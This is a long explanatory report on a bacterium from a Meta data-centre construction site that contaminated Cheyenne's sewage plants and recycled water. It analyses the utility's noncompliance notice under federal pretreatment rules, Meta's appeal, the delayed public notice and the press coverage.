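On 2 July 2026 the utility issued Goat Systems a notice of significant noncompliance, alleging pass-through and interference at both treatment plants and in the recycled water system. All three terms come from federal rules on industrial waste water, where their meanings are narrower than in ordinary speech. The utility has described a bacterium that its plants could not remove and an expensive clean-up. But the federal definitions of pass-through and interference normally also require a breach of the plants' own permits, and no published account of the notice identifies one.

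### Who regulates what goes into a sewer

A sewage plant that releases water into a creek needs a discharge permit under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution. In Wyoming, the state issues these permits. A factory or building site that uses a city sewer does not need one, because its waste water goes to the plant first. Instead, it has to follow the pretreatment rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *General Pretreatment Regulations for Existing and New Sources of Pollution*. These rules mainly aim to keep out anything that would disrupt the plant, spoil its sludge or pass through it into a river. They also aim to make waste water easier to recycle, so the loss of Cheyenne's irrigation supply is close to what they were written to prevent.

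A city utility with an approved pretreatment programme decides who may discharge and on what conditions, inspects and samples the dischargers, and punishes violations. A state with its own approved programme can supervise such utilities. Otherwise the EPA does. Wyoming has long issued discharge permits but has no approved pretreatment programme, so the EPA supervises Cheyenne's utility.

The EPA has used that position before. AI Analytics' *Cheyenne Board of Public Utilities*, a copy of a federal enforcement record, shows that in fiscal year 2005 the agency ordered the utility to comply with the rules after a "failure to enforce reporting requirements and effluent limits". The EPA imposed no penalty. The order is too old to reveal much about the utility's work in 2026, but it shows that the EPA can take action against the utility for ignoring an industrial discharge.

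The EPA can also act directly against a discharger. If the agency notifies a utility of a pass-through or interference violation and the utility does not begin enforcement within 30 days, the agency may do so itself. It may also seek its own penalty if it considers the utility's too small. No news account mentions the EPA taking either step in Cheyenne.

### The temporary authorization

Fortis probably needed permission to use the sewer even if the flush water was clean. The City of Cheyenne's *An Ordinance Amending Certain Sections of Chapter 13.20, Wastewater Treatment and Disposal* (2023), an unsigned draft of changes to the sewer code, prohibits discharging deionised water, cooling water that has not touched any product, or unpolluted waste water without specific authorisation from the utility. Such water uses capacity in a treatment plant without needing treatment. The purified flush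 water that some reports describe could easily fall under this clause.

The draft lists an "authorization to discharge", alongside permits and letters, as one way for the utility to control a discharger. The federal rules let a utility control smaller users by permit, order "or similar means", but a "significant industrial user" needs an individual permit or something equivalent. That document must include discharge limits, sampling requirements and a statement of the penalties, and may last no more than five years.

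A user can count as significant if it discharges an average of 25,000 gallons of process waste water a day. Averaged over the 68 days from 15 January to 24 March, the site's discharge was less than half that threshold, but the same volume released in under 32 days would have exceeded it. The utility can also classify a smaller user as significant if it sees a reasonable potential for harm. If the discharge was spread over the full 68 days, a temporary authorization looks like an ordinary choice for a short job.

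The utility explained its conditions for the authorization at the planning meeting in autumn 2025, but press accounts do not reproduce them. They could matter a great deal to the appeal. If one required Fortis to test for bacteria, for example, or to report water that had stood for weeks, the utility might be able to prove a breach of the authorization without proving pass-through or interference. No report suggests that the utility has alleged such a breach.

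### Pass-through and interference

*C. gilardii* is not a regulated contaminant, so no numerical limit applied to it. The general prohibition in the federal rules still covers any pollutant that causes pass-through or interference, and the Clean Water Act counts "biological materials" as pollutants. Whether the discharge broke that prohibition therefore depends on whether the bacterium caused either effect.

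Under the federal definition, pass-through means that a discharge leaves the treatment plant for public waters in amounts that cause a violation of the plant's discharge permit. For interference, the discharge must both inhibit or disrupt the plant and "therefore" cause a permit violation or prevent the lawful use or disposal of sewage sludge. Under both definitions, the discharge need only be a contributing cause.

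| Federal requirement | What the utility has reported |
|---|---|
| Pass-through: the pollutant reaches public waters | The bacterium entered Crow Creek and Dry Creek |
| Pass-through: it causes a permit violation | No violation in published accounts |
| Interference: it disrupts the plant or its operations | Changes to how both plants ran; closure of the recycled water system |
| Interference: the disruption causes a permit violation or a sludge problem | Neither in published accounts |

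Disrupting the recycled water system counts as disrupting the treatment works, because the federal definition of a treatment works includes equipment for storing and recycling sewage. But losing irrigation water does not satisfy the other half of the federal definition of interference. Tom's Hardware wrote that the discharge disrupted treatment enough to trigger both findings under the city code and the federal rules. Under the federal rules, disruption alone is not enough, however serious it is.

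The utility's stated reasons have the same gap. In its timeline, quoted by WyoFile, the utility justifies enforcement by citing the labour and expense of cleaning and sampling, the changes at the plants, the use of drinking water for irrigation and the "passthrough of the bacteria" to the two creeks. Wastewater Digest summarises the reasons similarly, saying that the plants could not effectively remove the bacterium and that the clean-up took significant resources. The utility seems to be using "pass-through" in its everyday sense, to mean that the bacterium went into the plants and came out again.

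There may still have been a permit violation. Sewage plant permits usually limit things such as gut bacteria, suspended solids, ammonia and leftover chlorine. *C. gilardii* would not count towards any of these limits, but the operators' response to it could have breached one. For example, discarding sludge faster might have reduced ammonia removal, and stronger disinfection might have put too much chlorine into a creek. The plants' monitoring reports to the state would show whether either happened. However, it would be odd for the utility not to mention a violation that its case depends on.

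The city code could give the utility a better answer, because the federal rules let cities be stricter. The Cheyenne draft sometimes uses "pass through" loosely, applying it to grease that escapes from a restaurant's trap into the sewer, well before any treatment plant. If the code's formal definition is equally loose, the utility may not need to show a permit violation. But the draft also ties a discharger's defence to whether the utility was complying with its state permit, which suggests the federal meaning. Another Wyoming city's code, published by eCode360, follows the federal definition almost word for word. Cheyenne's probably does too, since cities tend to copy the federal text to get their programmes approved.

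### What makes noncompliance "significant"

At least once a year, a utility must publish the names of industrial users that were in significant noncompliance during the previous 12 months. For a user below the "significant" threshold, the Code of Federal Regulations offers three ways to qualify:

- The utility determines that a violation caused pass-through or interference, which includes endangering its staff or the public.
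- A discharge causes imminent endangerment to people or the environment, or leads the utility to use its emergency power to stop it.
- The utility determines that some other violation will harm the running of its pretreatment programme.

The notice, as reported, relies on pass-through and interference, so the missing permit violation is again a problem. The phrase "the utility determines" gives officials some room to judge the facts, but hardly lets them ignore part of a definition.

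The emergency criterion might have been a better choice. The utility stopped the discharge by a verbal order on 24 March, and this criterion does not mention a permit violation. However, the federal emergency power is for discharges that reasonably appear to pose an imminent threat to people's health or welfare, and the utility later called the public health risk low. Meta has already used such statements, telling The Guardian that the utility's records confirm "no impact to the public or environment". That is a generous reading, because the records also describe the bacterium entering two creeks.

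The last criterion is very broad, but there must still be a violation of something. A breach of the temporary authorization would do.

### From the verbal order to the fine

After the verbal order, the utility sent Fortis a letter revoking its authorization. Published accounts do not give the letter's date. The *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* could not reach Fortis to ask where it was hauling its wastewater.

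The City of Cheyenne's draft normally requires the utility to give seven days' notice before it revokes a permit. The utility can skip the notice if it has reason to believe that a user is threatening the public, the environment or the treatment works. The user may then ask for a hearing, which must take place within two business days. This power is wider than the federal emergency power because it also covers threats to the treatment works, so it fits the March order fairly well. Fortis is not reported to have asked for a hearing.

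In the July notice, the utility added a $10,000 fine and indicated that it would seek to recover its clean-up costs. The federal rules require a utility to be able to impose penalties of at least $1,000 a day for each violation. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would reach $10,000 after ten days and $68,000 after 68 days. No account explains how the utility set the fine. According to Wyoming Public Media, Meta wants the utility to treat the $10,000 as paid under protest and without admission of liability.

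### Is the suspension permanent?

The utility has permanently ended the Meta site's discharge privileges. It has also stopped accepting waste water from fill-and-flush work and closed-loop cooling at any data centre, but this wider suspension lasts "until further notice", as Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine reported. Reports often confuse the two measures.

Other accounts also suggest that the suspension is indefinite. In early July Wastewater Digest described the wider measure as a pause while the utility reviewed its policies. Strong told The Guardian that the shutdown would last "until we can find out more information". Tolman called it a new policy prohibiting such discharges, which sounds more final, but such a policy can be temporary.

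The utility may not need a new law to keep the ban going. If the 2023 draft is in force, deionised and unpolluted water already needs specific authorisation, which the utility can decline to give. Used coolant may contain glycol, which is oxygen-demanding, but the draft bans oxygen-demanding waste only in amounts that will cause interference. A small, slow release of glycol might not do that, so a total ban on coolant goes further than this clause.

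A permanent rule could also require more procedure. Under federal rules, before a utility enforces a new discharge limit, it must individually notify anyone who has asked for notice and give them a chance to respond. Developers with data centres under construction would have good reason to request notice.

### Meta's five arguments

*Meta wants hearing, $10K fine refunded in data center water case* (Thuermer, 2026), published by WyoFile, gives the fullest account of the six-page appeal. Meta asks the utility's board to withdraw the notice and refund the $10,000 fine. The utility will not comment while the appeal is pending, so most of the replies below come from the rules or from its earlier statements.

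Meta argues that the notice names the wrong company, because Fortis held the authorization and received both the verbal order and the revocation letter, while Goat Systems did nothing connected with the discharges. The utility's conduct in March supports this argument. It sent its letter to Fortis, which is hard to explain if it regarded Goat Systems as the discharger.

The utility's best reply is that the city's general prohibition covers more than permit holders. Under the draft, no industrial user may contribute, "or cause to be contributed, directly or indirectly", a harmful pollutant. Goat Systems reportedly hired Fortis, and a company that commissions a flush arguably causes the resulting waste water. This argument works only if Goat Systems was also an "industrial user". The federal definition, "a source of Indirect Discharge", could cover a site's developer as well as its builder.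 The authorization application should show which company presented itself to the utility as the user.

This is probably Meta's strongest objection to the notice as written, but it would not help the project much overall, because the utility could withdraw the notice and issue another to Fortis. Meta might then still bear the cost, depending on its contract with the builder. In its email to the *Tribune Eagle*, Meta added that it was not suggesting "that any party acted improperly".

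**The notice gives no legal basis for the fine.** The utility can answer that the notice cites pass-through and interference, which the code forbids, and that federal rules require the utility to have the power to impose penalties. That would justify a fine in principle, but it does not explain the amount or the number of violations and days the utility counted. Meta could make the argument much stronger by pointing to the missing permit violation, but press summaries of the appeal do not mention it.

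**The evidence is insufficient.** The federal rules require a utility to take and analyse samples with enough care "to produce evidence admissible in enforcement proceedings". In practice, the utility needs records of who took the sample, how they stored it and who handled it afterwards, as well as the quality-control results that Meta has asked for. If those records are poor, a hearing officer could give the March sample little weight even if its result was correct.

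However, the normal standard of proof in administrative hearings is that a claim is more likely true than not, so the utility does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A positive sample from the site's tank, together with the same species at the plants, could meet that standard if the paperwork is sound. The discharger could still be held responsible if a second source were found, because the federal definitions cover a discharge that acts "in conjunction with" others.

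Meta's weakest argument is that there is no significant noncompliance now, because the discharges stopped for good in March and any contamination is gone. The federal category covers the previous 12 months, and the notice came little more than three months after the last discharge. If a violation no longer counted once it stopped, a utility could hardly ever punish a short one. Fortis's quick response would be a better reason to reduce the fine than to cancel the notice.

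**The utility has not shown that Goat Systems caused the clean-up costs.** Meta argues that the utility "has failed to prove the causal basis" for those costs, according to WyoFile. The draft code lets the utility bill an industrial user for extraordinary costs due to interference, damage, pass-through or necessary maintenance. The utility may charge labour, equipment, materials and reasonable legal fees to "the owner or the industrial user", and the debt may become a lien (a legal claim on property).

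Much of this wording favours the utility. "Damage" and "maintenance" do not obviously depend on a permit violation, and the reference to the owner could cover Meta's side even if Fortis was the discharger. But the clause is in a part of the code about control programmes for particular trades, and the draft includes programmes for restaurants and vehicle workshops but none for data centres. The utility may create others and apply them through an authorization to discharge, so whether the clause applies here depends largely on whether it did so.

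The utility would also have to connect each cost to the discharge. That is fairly easy for disinfecting the pond. It is harder for the drinking water used on the grass, because some of it would have gone into the irrigation supply anyway. Meta could argue that some cleaning was avoidable, since the utility started the irrigation system when it already knew about the bacterium. That argument might reduce the bill, but it would not show that the discharge was harmless. No report mentions that the utility has sent a bill yet.

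### The defence of not knowing

The federal rules and the Cheyenne draft both provide a defence that does not appear in press summaries of the appeal. A discharger can avoid liability for pass-through or interference if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that its waste water would cause them. The satisfactory test that Mayor Collins mentioned would help to prove this lack of knowledge, as would the fact that the utility did not normally test for *C. gilardii*.

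Where no local limit exists for the pollutant, as seems to be the case here, the discharger must also show that its waste water had not changed substantially from what it discharged earlier, when the plants were complying with their permits. This is easier for a factory that has released the same waste for years than for a new building site, which has no such history. The site might try to rely on its first few weeks of discharges, but if bacteria then multiplied in the pipes, the water did change. The defence would probably fail for that reason, even if nobody on the site knew the bacterium was there.

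### The hearing and the state of the appeal

Meta has asked for a contested-case hearing, the administrative version of a trial. Each side presents documents and witnesses, who testify under oath and face questions from the other side. A hearing officer keeps a formal record. The final decision must be based on that record, and the loser can ask a court to review the decision. Meta called the notice "arbitrary, capricious" and "unsupported by substantial evidence", which are the standards courts apply in such reviews, so its lawyers were evidently preparing for one.

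Under the draft code, the utility itself conducts hearings about permits and sewer service, but Meta wants the state's independent hearing office to handle this one. The request is understandable, because the utility collected the evidence, issued the fine and may want to be repaid. A hearing could bring out information that neither side has published. Meta could demand the laboratory's quality-control records, and the utility could demand the full reports of Fortis's consultant, including the dates and methods of the negative tests.

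The utility says Meta appealed on Friday 10 July, while Tolman says it was Monday 13 July. Wyoming Public Media's account supports the Monday date. It says Meta filed the appeal on the day of a city council meeting, and it quotes Collins, apparently from about then, as expecting the utility's timeline later that week or the following Monday. The timeline came out on Monday 20 July. Meta may have emailed the appeal on the Friday and formally delivered it after the weekend.

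Whether Meta appealed on 10 July or 13 July could matter if a short deadline applied. The draft allows seven days from receipt of a notice to request a hearing about a permit or a disconnection. Under that deadline, an appeal on 10 July would be in time if the notice had arrived on 3 July or later, and an appeal on 13 July would be in time if it had arrived on 6 July or later. The deadline may not apply to a fine, and no report mentions a dispute about lateness.

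No published report from August to early December 2026 mentions a hearing, a ruling, a settlement or an end to the suspension. The latest accounts of a pending appeal date from 9 September, when The Guardian covered the case and Infobae's *Detectan una bacteria en aguas residuales de un centro de datos* (2026) repeated much of its story in Spanish. Both describe an appeal against the decision to stop accepting waste water, whereas the earlier, more detailed reports from Wyoming describe a challenge to the notice, the fine and the possible clean-up bill.

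## When the public was told, and how politicians, press and voters responded

The utility knew for four months that *C. gilardii* was in the city's sewage before it told residents. The state laboratory identified the species on 23 February, and the first press release came out on 26 June. By then crews had finished cleaning the recycled water system, Fortis had not used the sewer for three months, and the city council had voted down a pause on new data centres.

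### Who knew before June

The utility told the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality as soon as it had the laboratory's result. News accounts mention no public notice from the department. Fortis knew of the problem by 24 March, when the utility ordered it to stop discharging. It is unclear when Meta found out, but press accounts quote neither company on the bacterium before July. Meta later told Tolman it was important that the community had "all the information about what happened". Meta's complaint about unpublished test data was fair at the time, but its builder had known of the problem for three months and had not announced it either.

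Elected officials seem to have learned late. Mayor Patrick Collins told Heatmap in early July, "We learned here a week or so ago." He may have meant the bacterium itself or only its link to a data centre. Some city staff probably noticed in the spring that their parks had switched to drinking water, though they may not have known why.

During the delay, on 26 May, the council rejected a one-year moratorium on new data centres by 8 votes to 1. The utility had traced the bacterium to Meta's site two months earlier. Wyoming Public Media's *No pause on data centers for Cheyenne* (2026) reported that city staff would have spent the year studying five subjects, including water use and environmental effects. Residents spoke for about three and a half hours, and supporters of the pause raised concerns about water. Some councillors replied that earlier studies and testimony had already answered the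 questions.

If Collins's account is right, the councillors voted without knowing that their own utility had blamed a data centre site for contaminating the sewers. Knowing this probably would not have changed the result, which was 8 to 1, but it would have made it hard to argue that the questions about water were settled.

### From an unnamed user to Meta

The utility framed its 26 June release as a reminder to all customers not to put hazardous substances into the sewer. The release attributed the bacterium to "an industrial user within the system" and did not mention data centres. Someone skimming it could have taken it for routine advice about drains.

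Exie Brown, a Cheyenne resident and Republican candidate for the state house, then announced on social media that the industrial user was a data centre, citing "a credible source with knowledge of" the investigation. Brown told Heatmap that he had received a piece of paper with the bacterium's name on it because his source wanted to keep the matter off the phones. He said the source had also told him that the data centre was Meta's and that officials had known since February.

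Voters had good reason to be cautious, because an anonymous tip to a candidate in an election year was thin evidence. But the utility's timeline later matched Brown's main points, that the utility had identified the bacterium in February and traced it to the Meta site.

WyoFile credits the *Wyoming Tribune Eagle* with first identifying the industrial user as a contractor for Meta. The newspaper interviewed Frank Strong on 2 July, the day the utility issued its violation notice to Goat Systems. The utility may have issued the notice sooner because of Brown's statement, or it may have planned to issue it that week anyway.

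The utility promised Rogelberg and Heatmap a press conference the following week. After Meta appealed, the utility dropped that plan and stopped answering questions. On 20 July it published its timeline, a list of answers and 612 pages of records. According to WyoFile, it released the records because people had filed requests for them, so the release is weak evidence of how open the utility would otherwise have been.

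### The fear of "public panic"

The utility wrote in its published answers that the low health risk "did not justify a public notification that could result in public panic". It said it had to weigh public safety, the affected area and the level of risk.

This was a better reason for not telling the public in February than in late April. The irrigation season had not yet started in February, so people could be exposed to the bacterium mainly in the creeks, where few would wade in winter. By the end of April the utility had started the recycled water system and shut it down again, and some residents may already have walked through its spray.

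A notice at that point would have let a transplant patient with a new cough mention the exposure to a doctor. That could have helped, because hospital laboratories can misidentify *C. gilardii* and some commonly used antibiotics do not work against it. The utility could also have alerted hospitals privately, with no risk of panic, but news accounts do not mention that it did. In its June release, it sensibly warned the elderly and people with weak immune systems, but by then the sprinklers had not used recycled water for about two months.

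The worry about panic also looks exaggerated. Residents were angry and suspicious when they found out, but no report describes a panic. Their reaction is an imperfect test, because they heard about the bacterium only after the cleaning was over. Still, the delay damaged trust, and a reader commenting on WyoFile's report wrote that the utility had swapped panic "for public skepticism".

In a press release on 9 July, Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office objected to the four months of silence and to the later naming of Meta. Hageman said residents had a right to know "as soon as contaminations occur". Taken literally, that is too strict, because on 15 January the laboratory had only white colonies that nobody could identify. But her argument is strong for 23 February, when the utility knew the species, and stronger still for the end of April.

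The utility had more reason to withhold the company's name than to withhold news of the bacterium. It had one reported positive sample from the site, and a public accusation would have been hard to retract. Erin Lamb's explanation that officials first had to verify the source is a reasonable one for not naming the company. It does not explain why they said nothing about the bacterium, because the utility could have announced it without naming anyone, as it eventually did.

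### Did the cooling system cause the contamination?

Hageman also said in the release that "the system marketed to reduce a data center's water consumption caused this contamination". In her letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, she wrote more cautiously that the contamination "seemingly" came from the closed-loop system. The Guardian later quoted the statement from the release.

The letter fits the evidence better. Meta disputes that the site was the source, and nobody has reported finding the bacterium inside the cooling pipes. Even if the utility is right that the bacterium came from the site, it could have multiplied in the storage tank instead.

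Hageman's claim is also wrong to blame closed loops. Builders have to clean new pipes in evaporative cooling systems too, which also produces dirty flush water. If the bacterium grew in stagnant water on the site, the fault would lie mainly in how the builder stored, tested and released that water. Hageman would have a stronger case if investigators found the plants' strain in slime from the pipes and showed that a closed system's narrow channels, or the long periods water stands in them, had helped it grow.

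### The mayor, the business group and the candidates

Collins called the incident "unfortunate and highly regrettable" and admitted that it would make arguing for more data centres "a little tougher". He also told Heatmap that it would have attracted less interest if something other than a data centre had been responsible. This is partly true. An earlier discharge in Cheyenne set off alarms for potentially explosive material, according to Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine, and it did not become national news. But the magazine does not suggest that the earlier discharge shut down the city's recycled water for two months, as this one did. A shutdown that long would have been worth reporting whoever was responsible.

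In the *Tribune Eagle* report that Recently Heard reposted, Betsey Hale of Cheyenne LEADS stressed that the incident happened during construction and that the data centre was not yet running. She was right, though many later accounts did not make this distinction. She also said that the bacterium had entered at a level that was "monitored, caught", which was too generous, because the utility had found it by chance.

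Meta pointed to its local water projects in an email that Tolman quoted. The company pays for devices that filter storm water near the data centre and is helping a conservation district to restore Crow Creek, one of the two creeks that the bacterium entered. These projects may help the creek, but they are unrelated to what was in the flush water.

The news came during an election campaign in which data centres were already an issue. WyoFile published its report on the contamination alongside answers that candidates for governor had given to its election guide. Three Republicans were quoted. Brent Bien wanted to repeal tax cuts for data centres, Eric Barlow wanted local communities to decide on proposals, and Megan Degenfelder listed closed-loop cooling among the conditions she would set. The quoted answers concern data centres in general, so they are not evidence of how the candidates reacted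 to the bacterium. Governor Mark Gordon signed his executive order on data centres in early June, before the contamination became public, so it cannot have been a reaction to the public news.

Opinion did not follow party lines either. Hageman is a close ally of President Trump, who called data centres a "golden goose" and wrote that communities without them would end up poor, The Guardian reported.

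### The annexation vote and the petition

Even after the news, the council annexed nearly 3,500 acres outside the city in July, mostly for another data centre, for Microsoft. It first heard about five hours of public testimony. Most objectors wanted to slow down data centre development, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Petition challenging Cheyenne's Microsoft data center fails* (2026).

Opponents then had 20 days to collect about 2,700 signatures, equal to 10% of the city's voters, for a public vote on the annexation. Cowboy State Daily's *Petition To Stop Cheyenne Data Center Falls Short* (2026) reported that opponents handed in nearly 3,300 signatures, but the city clerk accepted fewer than 1,800. The most common reason for rejection was that the signer lived outside the city, and the second was that the signer wasn't on the county's voter register. Heather Madrid, an organiser, blamed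 the short deadline and Cheyenne Frontier Days, the annual rodeo festival, which filled the city with visitors and kept volunteers busy.

The valid signatures came from roughly 7% of the city's voters. That figure is a poor measure of opposition, since many opponents may never have met a volunteer and some of the rejected signers may live near the land in question. It is an even poorer measure of the reaction to the bacterium. Madrid said she objected less to data centres than to how the city approved them. In September she asked a court to overturn the annexation and the council's handling of the petition, and she has said she will continue.

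By late November the debate in the council chamber had moved to other subjects. Tolman reported in *Cheyenne City Council advances power generation rules, rejects data center ordinance* that proposed data centre standards failed because no councillor seconded the motion. The council had already approved nearly identical provisions on noise, water use and fire safety in another ordinance, so the rejection was less dramatic than the headline suggests. Residents who spoke were mainly worried about noise, particularly low-frequency hum. Madrid complained that the city was writing "the status quo into law". State lawmakers will take up their own bills on data centres' water, energy and construction in January, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Two court case conclusions, data center regulations, and more* (2026).

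### Common errors in the coverage

The utility has consistently said that the bacterium did not enter the drinking water, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily think otherwise. The title of Stan (2026), *Meta contractor contaminated Cheyenne's water, city says*, does not mention that the water was sewage and recycled irrigation water. Rogelberg's headline in *Fortune* refers to the city's "water system", although the article explains that drinking water was unaffected. Hageman's office wrote of a discharge "into water supplies", then acknowledged further down that officials saw no threat to drinking water.

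*Wyoming Water Recycling Finally Safe To Restart After Meta's Data Center Contamination* (Fadilpasic, 2026) correctly places the incident during construction, but its summary locates the contamination in a "water treatment facility". Many readers will associate that term with tap water, although Cheyenne's two affected plants treat sewage.

The Guardian misreported when the utility stopped accepting the waste water, and Infobae repeated the error. The Guardian probably confused the March order to Fortis with the wider ban in July. The utility had published a timeline with the correct date seven weeks before The Guardian's article.

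Heatmap and WyoFile made earlier mistakes that are easier to excuse because the timeline had not yet come out. Heatmap wrote that the recycled water system was shut down in February, about two months too early. WyoFile wrote that finding the source took months, but the utility had a positive result from the site 29 days after learning which species it was. Most of the delay came between that result and the public announcement.

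Loose wording did the most to spread the idea that a working data centre had released the water. Heatmap found a Facebook post, shared more than 2,600 times, that linked the bacterium to a "data center" and used it to attack closed-loop cooling as greenwashing. A group opposing data centres in Pennsylvania shared it. The post was right that the bacterium had entered the local watershed, since the utility reported it in two creeks. But people in Pennsylvania could take the post as evidence of what data centres release in normal operation, which it was not, because the water in Cheyenne was flush water.

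Some reports also stated the utility's finding as fact. Willson wrote that a data centre under construction "was found to have contaminated" the sewers, without saying in that sentence who had found this. It would be more accurate to write that the utility traced the bacterium to the site and that Meta disputes this.

Sources count the data centres differently. Rogelberg counted Meta's campus as one of 31 in Wyoming. WyoFile, citing the directory Data Center Map, gives the same number but says it includes planned ones. Cheyenne LEADS told Heatmap that ten were operating in and around the city.

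### Complaints in other states

Infobae reported that the discovery in Cheyenne led to complaints about water pollution from data centres in at least seven states. The number seems to come from The Guardian's article, which mentions seven: Wyoming, Georgia, Virginia, West Virginia, New York, Wisconsin and Oregon. But the Wisconsin and Oregon cases are disputes over access to records on how much water data centres use. The complaints in the other five states have little in common except that they involve data centres, and the Cheyenne discovery did not prompt them. The Georgia complaint, for instance, covers the past two years.

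| Place | What entered or might enter the water | Stage | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | *C. gilardii* | Construction | A positive sample from the site, according to the utility; Meta disputes the source |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | Dirt and metals | Probably construction, judging by the dirt | A river protection group's allegation |
| West Virginia | Storm water | Construction | Two floods at nearby houses |
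| Seneca Lake, New York | Hot water | Future operation | Opponents' warnings; the company says it obeys environmental law |

In Georgia, the group Flint Riverkeeper has said it will sue over a data centre run by the company QTS. It alleges that "massive" amounts of dirt and concentrations of metals entered the Flint River. The article gives no measurements. The metals would be the most relevant part for Cheyenne, where Jonathan Brant worried that the flush water contained them. But soil naturally contains metals such as iron and aluminium, so muddy water can test high for them even if none came from the building's equipment. Testing water upstream and downstream of the site would help identify the source, especially if the tests separated dissolved metals from those bound to soil.

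The West Virginia floods are better evidence of harm than an allegation about metals because they are easy to observe. But they concern the amount of water leaving a building site, and The Guardian does not report that the water was contaminated. To show that the site caused the floods, residents would also need to know how the land drained before building began.

Opponents in New York say a site on Seneca Lake could release water at 108 °F (42 °C). Trout suffer above about 70 °F (21 °C), but the danger to fish depends on how much hot water enters the lake and how quickly it mixes with cold water, and the article gives neither. The site has its own gas-fired power station, which probably accounts for much of the heat. The concern is a reasonable one to raise about a permit, but it is a prediction and is unrelated to cleaning new pipes.

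The strongest evidence may come from Virginia, where authorities have already taken enforcement action against several data centres for waste water and wetland violations. The Guardian does not identify the companies or the pollutants. Filling in a marsh can also be a wetland violation, even if it releases no pollutant.

The Waterkeeper Alliance, a network of environmental groups, told The Guardian that 55 of its members were working on data centres and that 80% of those campaigns focused on possible pollution from discharged water. The figure measures concern among activists, not how often pollution happens.

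Few people outside the industry have the data needed for better figures. Chris Manganiello of Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, another group in Georgia, complained of a "void of information" about the contents of the waste water. Emma Uridge, an analyst at the Kansas Health Institute, told Heatmap that local governments get much of their technical information from developers. She also said the EPA was looking at the chemicals in cooling systems. That could help with glycol and corrosion inhibitors but would be unlikely to detect a bacterium growing in a tank. Cheyenne's 612 pages of records make it one of the better documented cases, despite the utility's long silence.

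### What polls and votes can show

Rogelberg cited a recent Gallup poll in which about 70% of Americans somewhat or strongly opposed building data centres in their area. Half the respondents gave environmental reasons such as water use, and 16% mentioned pollutants. The article does not give the exact question, the interview dates or the sample size, or specify whether the 16% refers to everyone polled or only to opponents. If it refers only to opponents, about 11% of all adults gave pollution as a reason (0.70 × 0.16).

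The poll cannot show how the Cheyenne incident affected public opinion. Rogelberg published the article on 10 July, eight days after the utility named Goat Systems, so Gallup probably did most or all of its interviews before the story was widely known. Wyoming has less than 0.2% of the country's population, so a typical national sample of 1,000 would include about two of its residents. To measure an effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the news, preferably in both Cheyenne and a similar city without such an incident.

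In September Infobae reported that opposition to data centres had become an issue for candidates of both parties in the November congressional elections. Election results are also a poor measure of whether events in Cheyenne influenced voters, because people choose a candidate for many reasons.
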